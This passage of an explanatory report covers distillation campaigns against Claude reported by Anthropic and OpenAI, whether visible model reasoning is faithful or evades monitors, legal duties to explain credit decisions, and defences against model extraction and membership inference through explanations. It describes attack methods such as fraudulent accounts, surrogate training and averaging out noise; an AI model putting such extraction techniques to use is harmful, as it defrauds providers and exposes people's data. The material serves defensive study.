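In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, its family of language models, without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.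 Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives a further account, covering seven Chinese companies. The table gives the exchange counts from the February and September reports.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
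| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The MEGEX attack needed 2.5 million queries in total to match its baseline's copy of a small image classifier.

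Some of the exchanges in the extraction campaign began with customers who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the replies for training. The forwarded material included companies' internal code and working login credentials.

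OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, reported a separate campaign on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says the operators were trying to obtain reasoning that the company withholds from users. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

These accounts describe campaigns that companies organised, not AI agents that set out to copy a model on their own. But SenseTime reportedly used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, while Zhipu used it to grade and clean training data.

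Anthropic can count the requests it receives, so the totals are probably its most reliable figures. Outsiders will find it harder to check who sent the requests, because Anthropic identified the companies from evidence such as network addresses and request metadata. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February report it uses the campaigns to argue for US limits on chip exports to China.

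The benefit to the rival models is even less certain. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. It also does not compare a student model trained on answers alone with one trained on the same answers plus reasoning, so the additional leakage from the reasoning is unknown.

### How the accused companies and China have responded

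The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to a June request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) writes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that, after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours.

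The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson urging the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US.

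Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method and uses it on its own models. It accuses rivals of using false identities to distil Claude without permission. Showing that distillation is common therefore doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts.

Some of the scepticism comes from outside the Chinese government. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

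### Summaries instead of full reasoning

Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, and says this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. A summary might report that the model compared three repayment plans and chose the cheapest. A model trained on this summary would get the conclusion but not the calculations behind it.

This probably protects more than hiding the ranges in a LIME report, because an attacker has no easy substitute for the missing steps of a stronger model's reasoning. But Anthropic says some companies obtained reasoning it had meant to withhold. Summaries also don't protect answers that are valuable in themselves, such as finished code, one of the MiniMax campaign's targets.

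Users lose a way of finding mistakes when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. Suppose a model misreads a date in an applicant's bank statements and concludes that their savings are falling. The full reasoning would probably contain the wrong date, and the applicant could point it out. A summary saying that the model had reviewed the account history would give them nothing to correct. It might also make confused reasoning look orderly.

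When providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, researchers lose evidence about how the model fails. Mayne and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 70B's full reasoning, so they could see that it was discussing some other model's boundary. From a summary, they might have learned only that it had compared several possible changes. Outside researchers can still study models that show their full reasoning, but the results may not apply to models that don't. For those models, the public has to rely on the provider's account of what the reasoning contains.

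In February, Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that would hinder distillation without making Claude worse for legitimate customers. In its September report, Anthropic doesn't say how much useful information the summaries leave out. A provider could measure this by planting errors in a set of problems and comparing how many errors people catch with the full reasoning and with the summary.

### Whether visible reasoning is an explanation

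Even the full text may not give the real reasons for an answer. Mayne and colleagues describe this as a matter of debate and cite work on both sides. In the work they cite, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reported that models' step-by-step reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer, while Emmons and colleagues (2025) concluded that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need written reasoning to do the task.

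These findings are compatible, because written reasoning can serve different purposes. In a long calculation, a model may depend on the intermediate results it has written down, so the text is part of how it reaches the answer. A lending decision may be simple enough for the model to make without writing anything. The model could then cite low savings in its written reasoning even if it had based the decision on the applicant's postcode.

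A tester can check a model's stated reasoning against its behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues did with counterfactuals. If the stated reason for a decision is low savings, the tester can raise the savings, change nothing else and see whether the decision changes. One test wouldn't establish the whole cause, but repeated failures would show that the stated reasons are unreliable. Until someone has run such tests, visible reasoning is better treated as a claim about the decision than as an explanation of it.

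A company that distils the model has much less need for the reasoning to be faithful. If the written steps lead to correct answers, a student model can learn from them even if the teacher reached its own answer in some other way. Explanations of classifiers generally help an attacker because they contain accurate information about the target's behaviour, but written reasoning can be valuable to a rival without that accuracy. A provider therefore can't assume that unfaithful reasoning is safe to publish.

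## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

A company that discovers its explanations are leaking information may be legally required to keep giving them. Lenders in both the EU and the US have to tell refused applicants something about the reasons. Hamdache and colleagues cite these duties to explain why some services return explanations. But the laws cover only certain decisions, so a cloud service that labels holiday photographs could stop providing them. The laws also require much less detail than most published attacks need.

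### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing an online credit application. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on the meaning of that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025.

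The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said that it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, and a dispute about enforcing that decision reached the EU court.

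The duty applied to Dun & Bradstreet even though the operator had made the final decision. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the EU court had held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

A court in Vienna had asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included the formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the exact ranges of data that receive the same value. For a score that adds up points, these items make up nearly the whole model. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check that the company had applied the same rule.

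The EU court instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, clearly enough for the person to understand which data it used and to contest the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in the calculation doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining the decision.

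The court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, the national court could accept a counterfactual, meaning an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The national court decides, so a company can't assume that a counterfactual will always satisfy the law. The ruling also doesn't require the closest counterfactual. The lender could tell the applicant at (2, 1) that an income of 5 would have been enough with the same savings. That is true and useful, but the exact threshold is 4.5, so the applicant doesn't learn a point on the decision boundary.

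#### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The EU court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The EU court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be weighed case by case and the person can't be refused all the information.

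The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data, which can happen when a tool such as DiCE returns a real customer's record as a counterfactual. The court repeated its earlier advice that companies should, where possible, communicate in a way that doesn't infringe anyone else's rights. A lender therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to avoid explanations built from training records.

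An open explanation interface might weaken a company's trade secret claims. Under the EU definition, information is a trade secret only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that returns exact counterfactuals to anyone who asks could have trouble showing that it took such steps.

Sending the information to an authority can settle a dispute, but it can be slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision in CK's favour and the EU court's ruling. A lender that refuses hundreds of people a day needs a standard form of explanation it is willing to release without asking a regulator each time.

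### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

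Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It could apply if a loan officer reads the model's score and then refuses the application. However, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so an applicant would normally rely on the GDPR if the refusal was fully automated.

Article 86 doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide how the article is interpreted. BEUC also wants official guidelines, and wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked. Providing explanations unasked would leave more reports for a thief to find, but it wouldn't let outsiders query the model.

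#### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that date for Article 86. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, had already postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems.

The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and is not in the new timetable. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't specifically address. On this reading, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since August 2026.

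A lender could still argue that the right has no practical effect yet. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026), and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Article 111(2) gives the lender a better argument. If a high-risk system was in service before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. On a literal reading, a private lender that already uses a model could therefore avoid Article 86 even after December 2027 by leaving the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

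The published texts don't resolve this conflict. A cautious lender would act as if Article 86 already applied. An applicant automatically refused by a model in late 2026 could more safely rely on the GDPR, which the amendments don't affect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in consumer and business lending. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a creditor that refuses an application to give specific reasons. The CFPB, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary that creditors must disclose the principal reasons. It does not require a particular number but discourages listing more than four.

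The reasons a creditor gives have to be accurate. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the commentary's requirement that the reasons describe "the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet the creditor's internal standards.

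Under another passage of the commentary, a creditor doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. So the lender could list "income" and "savings" as reasons in its notice to the applicant at (2, 1) without disclosing a weight, a threshold or a counterfactual.

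In a notice of 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two circulars on these notices. One, from 2022, covered credit decisions made by complex algorithms. The other, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned creditors against giving reasons so broad that they obscure the real ones. The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies even though the CFPB withdrew the circulars. The withdrawal removed some official advice on how specific the reasons must be. The CFPB also announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what the law strictly requires, although states and other federal regulators share some of its powers.

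Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, and *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), from the law firm Husch Blackwell, list the same three major changes. The new rule rejects liability for neutral practices that have discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three concerns refusal notices, and in August 2026 the CFPB's commentary still required those notices to give the principal reasons for refusal.

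### What the attacks need beyond the legal minimum

All three laws entitle a person to an explanation of a decision about themselves, but most of the attacks need explanations for many inputs that the attacker chooses, including invented people, who have no rights under the GDPR or Article 86. The GDPR also describes access as a right to be exercised "at reasonable intervals", which is hard to reconcile with a thousand requests in an afternoon.

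| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the legal minimum provides |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model from gradients | Exact gradients | No gradients |
| Training a surrogate on counterfactuals | Often hundreds of counterfactuals for chosen inputs | At most an approximate counterfactual for a person's own decision |
| Copying a tree exactly | The nearest change within any chosen box, or a reliable "none" | No search within chosen limits |
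| Membership inference from one explanation | A full counterfactual or LIME's local model for each person tested, plus records of known membership | A few reasons, sent to the person concerned |
| Reconstructing a record from Shapley values | The victim's scores and many explained examples | Reasons without numerical scores |

The membership attack by Hamdache and colleagues comes closest to fitting within legal limits because it needs only one request per person. But to test whether a neighbour's record was in a lender's training data, the attacker would have to apply in the neighbour's name. Even then, a notice that listed only "income" and "savings" would not show the distance to the decision boundary.

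A lender can use LIME or SHAP internally to find the main reasons for refusing an applicant and put only those reasons in the refusal letter. The law requires the lender to explain its decisions, but not to give callers access to its explanation software. A company that returns exact counterfactuals to any caller for any input therefore does far more than the law requires. It could offer less detail, as long as the people it refuses still receive specific and accurate reasons. The accuracy requirement also limits how far a company can distort an explanation to protect its model.

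Explanations that stay within legal limits can still reveal a model's decision rule when people combine them. Suppose the lender tells the applicant at (2, 1) that an income of 4.5 would have been enough, and tells another applicant, at (1, 3), that 3.5 would have been enough. Each letter reasonably explains one decision, but together they give two points on the boundary, which are enough to work out the lender's rule. A linear model with 20 features would take at least 20 such letters, along with the applications they refer to. Notices that meet only the US minimum avoid this problem because they contain no thresholds, but they also don't tell applicants how much more they need to earn.

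### Requests made by an AI agent

The GDPR right belongs to the "data subject", the Article 86 right belongs to the "affected person", and the US notice goes to the applicant. None of these provisions mentions AI agents. If an agent submits a real application for its user, the decision concerns the user, who should therefore keep the right to an explanation. If an agent submits invented applications to study the model, the decisions don't concern a real person.

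It is less clear whether a company must accept a request from an agent, send the explanation to it, or provide the explanation in a form that software can process, because the provisions don't cover these questions. Under the GDPR, someone who asks electronically for a copy of their data should normally receive it in a commonly used electronic form. An ordinary document would probably satisfy that rule, so the rule only weakly supports a right to a live interface. The company would also need a way to check that the agent had the user's permission.

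An agent comparing loans in the US might ask a lender whether it would accept the user, without meaning to apply. If the lender says no, it might still owe the user a notice with reasons, because the CFPB says a creditor has treated a request as an application if it evaluates the information, decides not to approve the request and communicates that decision to the consumer. The guidance doesn't settle whether telling the agent counts as telling the consumer, or whether a question about a hypothetical income would count as a request for credit.

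If 500 users of one agent service applied to the same lender, the service might hold 500 explanations, each of which the lender had good reason to provide. Each user's right to understand their own decision doesn't give the service a right to combine the explanations and copy the model, but these laws don't expressly forbid it. A lender that wanted to prevent this would have to rely on its contracts or trade secret law.

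## Defences that change the explanation

A company can make an explanation less revealing by training its model differently, adding noise to the explanation or leaving out detail. These measures protect different things, so a method that hides who was in the training data may do nothing to stop someone copying the model or working out an applicant's income from a report.

### Differential privacy

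Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. When M trains a model, the inequality also limits membership inference, because an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an attack can identify fewer than 0.2% of members if ε is 0.5 and at most about 0.7% if ε is 2. If ε is 8, the limit is above 100%, so it is no longer useful.

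DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network privately. At each training step, it caps each record's influence and adds random noise to the combined update.

An explanation computed only from a privately trained model can't weaken this guarantee, because the guarantee already holds against someone who has the whole model and could compute its gradients or search for counterfactuals themselves. Explanations may still help a real attacker get closer to the limit the guarantee sets.

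The argument fails if the explanation software also reads real records, because private training doesn't protect data that the software reads directly. LIME may take its ranges from past applicants' records, and DiCE may return one of those records as a counterfactual.

*Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) describes a method for protecting such records. Like LIME, the method explains a decision by fitting a simple model around the input, but it fits that model to a reference dataset and adds noise at each step. The privacy guarantee covers all the explanations a caller receives, and each one uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. By the simplest accounting, a total ε of 1 allows ten explanations at 0.1 each, although more careful accounting allows more.

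A lender can't stop explaining refusals when the privacy budget runs out, so Patel and colleagues reuse earlier explanations. If a new applicant closely resembles a previous one, the method returns the earlier explanation without using more of the budget. Once the budget runs out, it builds all new explanations from those already released. These are likely to be poor for an applicant unlike any before. In the experiments, training the underlying model more privately also made its explanations less accurate.

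### Private training in practice

In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) tested private training against membership attacks that use feature attributions. They took image networks already trained on a large public collection and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. The attacks reduce an image's attribution to one number, such as the sum of its absolute values, and compare it with the numbers from shadow models trained with and without that image.

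When the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy, the strongest attack identified 9.3% of the CIFAR-10 images used for fine-tuning, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the Food 101 image dataset, it identified about 21%. Private fine-tuning reduced the attacks to little better than guessing, though on CIFAR-10 they kept a slight advantage at ε = 8 and, for two explanation methods, at ε = 2. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is almost nonexistent, so the protection at that level is only an experimental result against these attacks.

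Huang and colleagues report that the models remained accurate, but in *DeepLeak*'s tests, private training reduced performance by 2.5% to 10%. Oksuz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that private training with practical settings could substantially damage both predictions and explanations. Fine-tuning probably reduces performance less because the network has already learned general features from public images. A lender with a table of customer records may have no comparable public data to start from. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations remained useful, and they say researchers still need to check this.

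### Clipping, masking and noise

*DeepLeak* changes a model's explanations without changing the model. It clips, masks and adds noise to the scores from five gradient-based methods that have no settings to adjust. Suppose an explanation gives three features scores of 9, 4 and 0.3. Clipping at 5 lowers the first score to 5, masking sets the weakest to 0, and noise might then change the three scores to 5.2, 3.7 and 0.1. This hides unusual values that could identify a training record, but it also hides that the first feature mattered more than twice as much as the second.

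The other ten methods, including LIME and SHAP, already have settings, so the researchers searched for settings that reveal less. For example, dividing a picture into fewer segments makes its explanation coarser. They measured leakage as the share of members that an attack identified from the explanation alone at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Across 15 methods and three image datasets, they report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average.

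Even a large percentage reduction can leave a serious leak. The table shows the share of members identified in some of the tests. ProtoDash explains a decision by showing representative examples from a dataset, and Anchors finds a few features that are enough to keep the answer the same.

| Explanation and data | Original | With *DeepLeak*'s changes | With private training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
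| LIME, CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SHAP, traffic signs | 28.8% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| Integrated Gradients, traffic signs | 43.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| ProtoDash, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 62.3% |

Private training did little to protect ProtoDash, as expected, because the method shows people real records. The rise for Anchors is more surprising. The attack was trained on members and non-members drawn from different distributions, so it may partly detect which collection an image came from. If so, some of these figures overstate how much the explanations revealed about membership.

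The 3.3% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. *DeepLeak* measures usefulness by sensitivity, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and treats lower sensitivity as better. A blank heat map never changes, so it would get a perfect score. Adding noise alone to saliency maps of traffic signs cut their sensitivity by 88%, which counts as a large improvement even though the maps became less accurate. Sensitivity rose in eight of the 45 combinations, by an average of 3.3% and at most 8.4%. The study therefore shows that simple changes can defeat this attack, but not that people can still learn what they need from the explanations.

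It also offers no formal guarantee, and the tests covered only images. Clipping a few pixels in a heat map may matter little to a viewer, but clipping an explanation with only ten features could remove the main reason an applicant was refused.

#### A defence for the wrong output

MemGuard, an older defence, slightly changes a model's confidence scores to disrupt attacks that infer membership from them, but it doesn't alter the explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, attacks that also used LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against a model protected by MemGuard.

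If a company adds noise to its explanations but returns exact probabilities, the probabilities can still reveal what the noise was meant to hide. A fair test of the defence must give the attacker everything the service returns and let them choose the most revealing combination.

### Making the model harder to copy

Training a model with differential privacy limits what it reveals about individual records but does not make the lender's rule harder to copy. A caller who receives the gradient (2, 1) still learns both weights.

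Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack Using Private Counterfactual Explanations*, used differential privacy to make the target model harder to copy. They applied it when training the generator, the neural network that produces the service's counterfactuals. The attacker has no real records, so it sends random inputs and trains a surrogate on the counterfactuals and the target's probabilities.

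On data about borrowers at risk of financial distress, the surrogate reached 83% to 87% fidelity with ordinary counterfactuals and 50 to 200 queries. With private counterfactuals, it reached only 60% to 75%. The next table compares private counterfactuals with no counterfactuals, using the same attack and 50 to 1,000 queries.

| Data | Fidelity with private counterfactuals | Fidelity without counterfactuals |
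|---|---|---|
| Financial distress | 60–83% | 57–79% |
| Credit card fraud | 63–82% | 60–81% |
| California house prices | 59–68% | 59–75% |

Private counterfactuals were therefore worth little to the attacker, and on the housing data they were worse than nothing.

The protection may depend on the attacker not knowing the data. The ordinary generator turned random inputs into more realistic records, so the attacker learned something about the population as well as the model. On the financial data, an error score for how unrealistic a record looks fell from 15.6 for the random inputs to 8.6 for their counterfactuals. With the private generator, the counterfactuals scored 15.7, so the attacker learned almost nothing about what real borrowers look like. An attacker who already had realistic records would need that information less, but Ezzeddine and colleagues didn't test that case.

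The private counterfactuals also did less to move the model towards the desired answer on two of the three datasets. They raised the probability of that answer by an average of 0.12 on the financial data, compared with 0.24 for ordinary counterfactuals, and by 0.45 on the fraud data, compared with 0.70. On the housing data they did slightly better, at 0.68 compared with 0.63. The changes they suggested were smaller on all three datasets. This is normally better for the user, but only if the change is enough to reverse the decision, and the study didn't count how many were. It also measured quality on random inputs, so the effect on real applicants is unknown.

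#### Noise that doesn't stop the attack

Small changes to an explanation may not hinder copying. Oksuz and colleagues describe DMEAE, an attack that trains a surrogate on artificial images and their explanations. When the service slightly perturbed the explanations, the attack's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. A surrogate learns from the overall pattern in many explanations, so it can tolerate small errors in each one. Removing the ranges from LIME reports also offers little protection, because an attacker can calculate similar ranges independently.

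Attackers can also average noise away. Suppose the lender adds fresh random noise to the income in each counterfactual, with a typical error of £5,000. Someone who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers reduces the error to about £500, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The lender could give the same answer to repeated questions, but the attacker could then ask about incomes a few pounds apart. Reusing answers for nearby inputs, as Patel and colleagues do, makes this harder. Their privacy budget also accounts for repeated questions, but it protects the reference records, not the decision boundary.

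A defence that works against one kind of attack may be untested against others. XRand, for example, randomises feature scores and comes up in discussions of private explanations, but its published tests are against an attack that plants hidden behaviour in a model.

### The cost of wrong advice

An attacker can average many noisy answers, but an applicant usually gets only one. The refused applicant at (2, 1) should hear that (4, 2) would be enough. If noise changes this to (3.6, 2.2), the applicant may spend a year raising their income by £16,000 and their savings by £12,000, and still be refused with a score of 9.4.

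The lender could check each noisy suggestion and send only those that the model would approve. If the lender trained the model privately, this check doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for the training data, because it uses only the model. If only the counterfactual generator is private, the check reveals information from an unprotected model. Valid advice can also become outdated if the lender retrains the model with fresh noise, which may move the decision boundary while the applicant is still saving.

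Rounding upwards is safer for the applicant, who is told £50,000 instead of the exact £45,000 and so aims £5,000 too high but gets the loan. An attacker learns nothing by repeating the same question, because the answer never changes, but can find a point on the boundary by varying the savings. The rounded answer is £50,000 when savings are just under 2 and drops to £40,000 when they reach exactly 2, which reveals such a point. Rounding therefore increases the number of questions the attacker has to ask, but it doesn't keep the rule secret.

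### True explanations that reveal less

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a method that aims to avoid false explanations altogether. It applies to models made of simple rules, where meeting any one rule leads to a refusal. Normally the service would explain a refusal by quoting the rule that the applicant met, which tells an attacker that everyone else who meets that rule will also be refused.

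Suppose a model has a rule that refuses anybody with an income below $5,000. Under Faithful Defense, the company might tell a 19-year-old applicant that the model refuses people aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the model also refuses older people with the same income. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation fits as few of the company's training records as possible, within a length limit. If an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the company repeats it and reveals nothing new.

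Tests of Faithful Defense on three credit datasets allowed up to three extra conditions and 2,000 queries. They compared it with quoting the original rule, adding random conditions, using LIME and giving no explanation. On two of the datasets, copies made from Faithful Defense explanations usually matched the target less well than copies made from the original rules or from rules with random conditions added. In some tests, the attacker did hardly better than with no explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset, which contained loan applications.

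After about 1,000 queries, LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Zhong and colleagues' own explanations did. They attribute this to their explanations being true, which lets an attacker add each one to the surrogate as a reliable rule. LIME's explanations were less reliable. When the researchers treated them as rules for refusing people, the rules wrongly covered 3% to 20% of the people the model would have accepted.

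A true explanation can still mislead. The 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that turning 21 would help, although age played no part in the decision. Zhong and colleagues argue that the company could split its income rule into one for younger people and one for older people without changing any decision, so the narrower statement describes an equivalent model. They also propose a notice that other reasons may exist. Applicants would still not know which condition to change. The added condition may also conflict with US credit rules, which require lenders to disclose the factors they actually considered. The method keeps the model's logic private partly by mixing relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and applicants cannot tell which are which.

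### Protecting the record being explained

None of these methods, including private training, does much to protect an applicant if an attacker obtains their explanation report. Oksuz and colleagues call for formal protection of the explained record itself, but the standard definition of differential privacy is poorly suited to this. It would require the service to give almost the same explanation whatever the applicant's details were, so the explanation couldn't show why the model refused that applicant.

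The same conflict arises with a weaker guarantee or ordinary noise. An error of 1 in the refused applicant's SHAP value of −4 for income would shift an attacker's estimate of that income by only £5,000. To make that estimate uncertain by ±£20,000, the lender would need noise of up to ±4, so the reported value for income could fall anywhere from −8 to 0. The same noise could change the value for savings from −2 to +2, which would wrongly indicate that low savings had helped the applicant.

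Leaving the numbers out of the explanation works better, and US lenders can do this in refusal notices. A thief can't recover the applicant's exact salary from such a notice, but still learns that the income was low by the lender's standards, which the applicant also needs to know.

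## Defences that limit who can ask and how often

A company can control who may request explanations and how many each requester gets, without changing the explanations themselves. Changing them would affect everyone who receives them, including the applicants they are meant to help.

### Query budgets

Suppose the lender allows each account ten explanations a month. Few honest applicants would reach the limit, but an attacker with one account would need more than eight years to collect 1,000 counterfactuals for training a surrogate.

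Almost any query limit would stop MEGEX, but a limit does much less against the exact attack on forests, which averaged fewer than 150 queries, or against a membership attack that needs one explanation per person. A limit can't protect a linear model if a single exact counterfactual is enough to copy it.

Oksuz and colleagues rate the evidence for query budgets as partial or indirect. AttackPilot's copies of face classifiers were worse under a limit of 3,000 queries, but those classifiers returned no explanations. Though the idea is untested, a budget should probably also deduct more for an explanation than for a plain decision, since one explanation can replace thousands of ordinary requests.

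### Detecting unusual requests

A company can also look for customers whose queries form a suspicious pattern. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an early detector of this kind, measures the distance from each new query to the most similar earlier query from the same customer that the model put in the same class. For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often made new images by altering old ones by a fixed amount, so many of their distances were nearly identical. PRADA raises an alarm when a customer's distances depart too far from a bell curve.

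On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks tested, with no false alarms. It caught two after 120 to 140 queries and the third after 5,560. On a model that recognises traffic signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks unless the researchers made it stricter. The stricter setting caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive pictures of the same sign as it approached. An agent that tried many slightly different incomes on its user's behalf might look suspicious for the same reason.

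PRADA also needs more than 100 distances before it can assess a customer's queries. Two of the five forests in Khouna and colleagues' experiment took fewer than 100 queries to copy, so the attack would have finished before the first check. *D-ADD* (2025) says that PRADA is unsuited to more general copying attacks, including one that sends ordinary pictures unrelated to the model's task. Many attacks that use counterfactuals start from realistic records, which may look just as ordinary.

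#### A detector for language-model traffic

A more recent detector, described by Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, evaluates a batch of requests instead of a single customer. It represents the meaning of each request sent to a language model as a list of numbers, then measures how much a batch of 1,500 requests differs from past honest traffic. The alarm threshold comes from comparing honest batches with one another, so the company needs no examples of attacks.

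The detector was tested on 14 pairings of attack requests with normal ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. The attack requests included medical questions and passages from Wikipedia, and the normal ones included chat messages, film reviews and news. The table compares the new detector with a version of PRADA adapted to the same batches.

| Share of the batch that comes from the attacker | New detector raises an alarm | Adapted PRADA raises an alarm |
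|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
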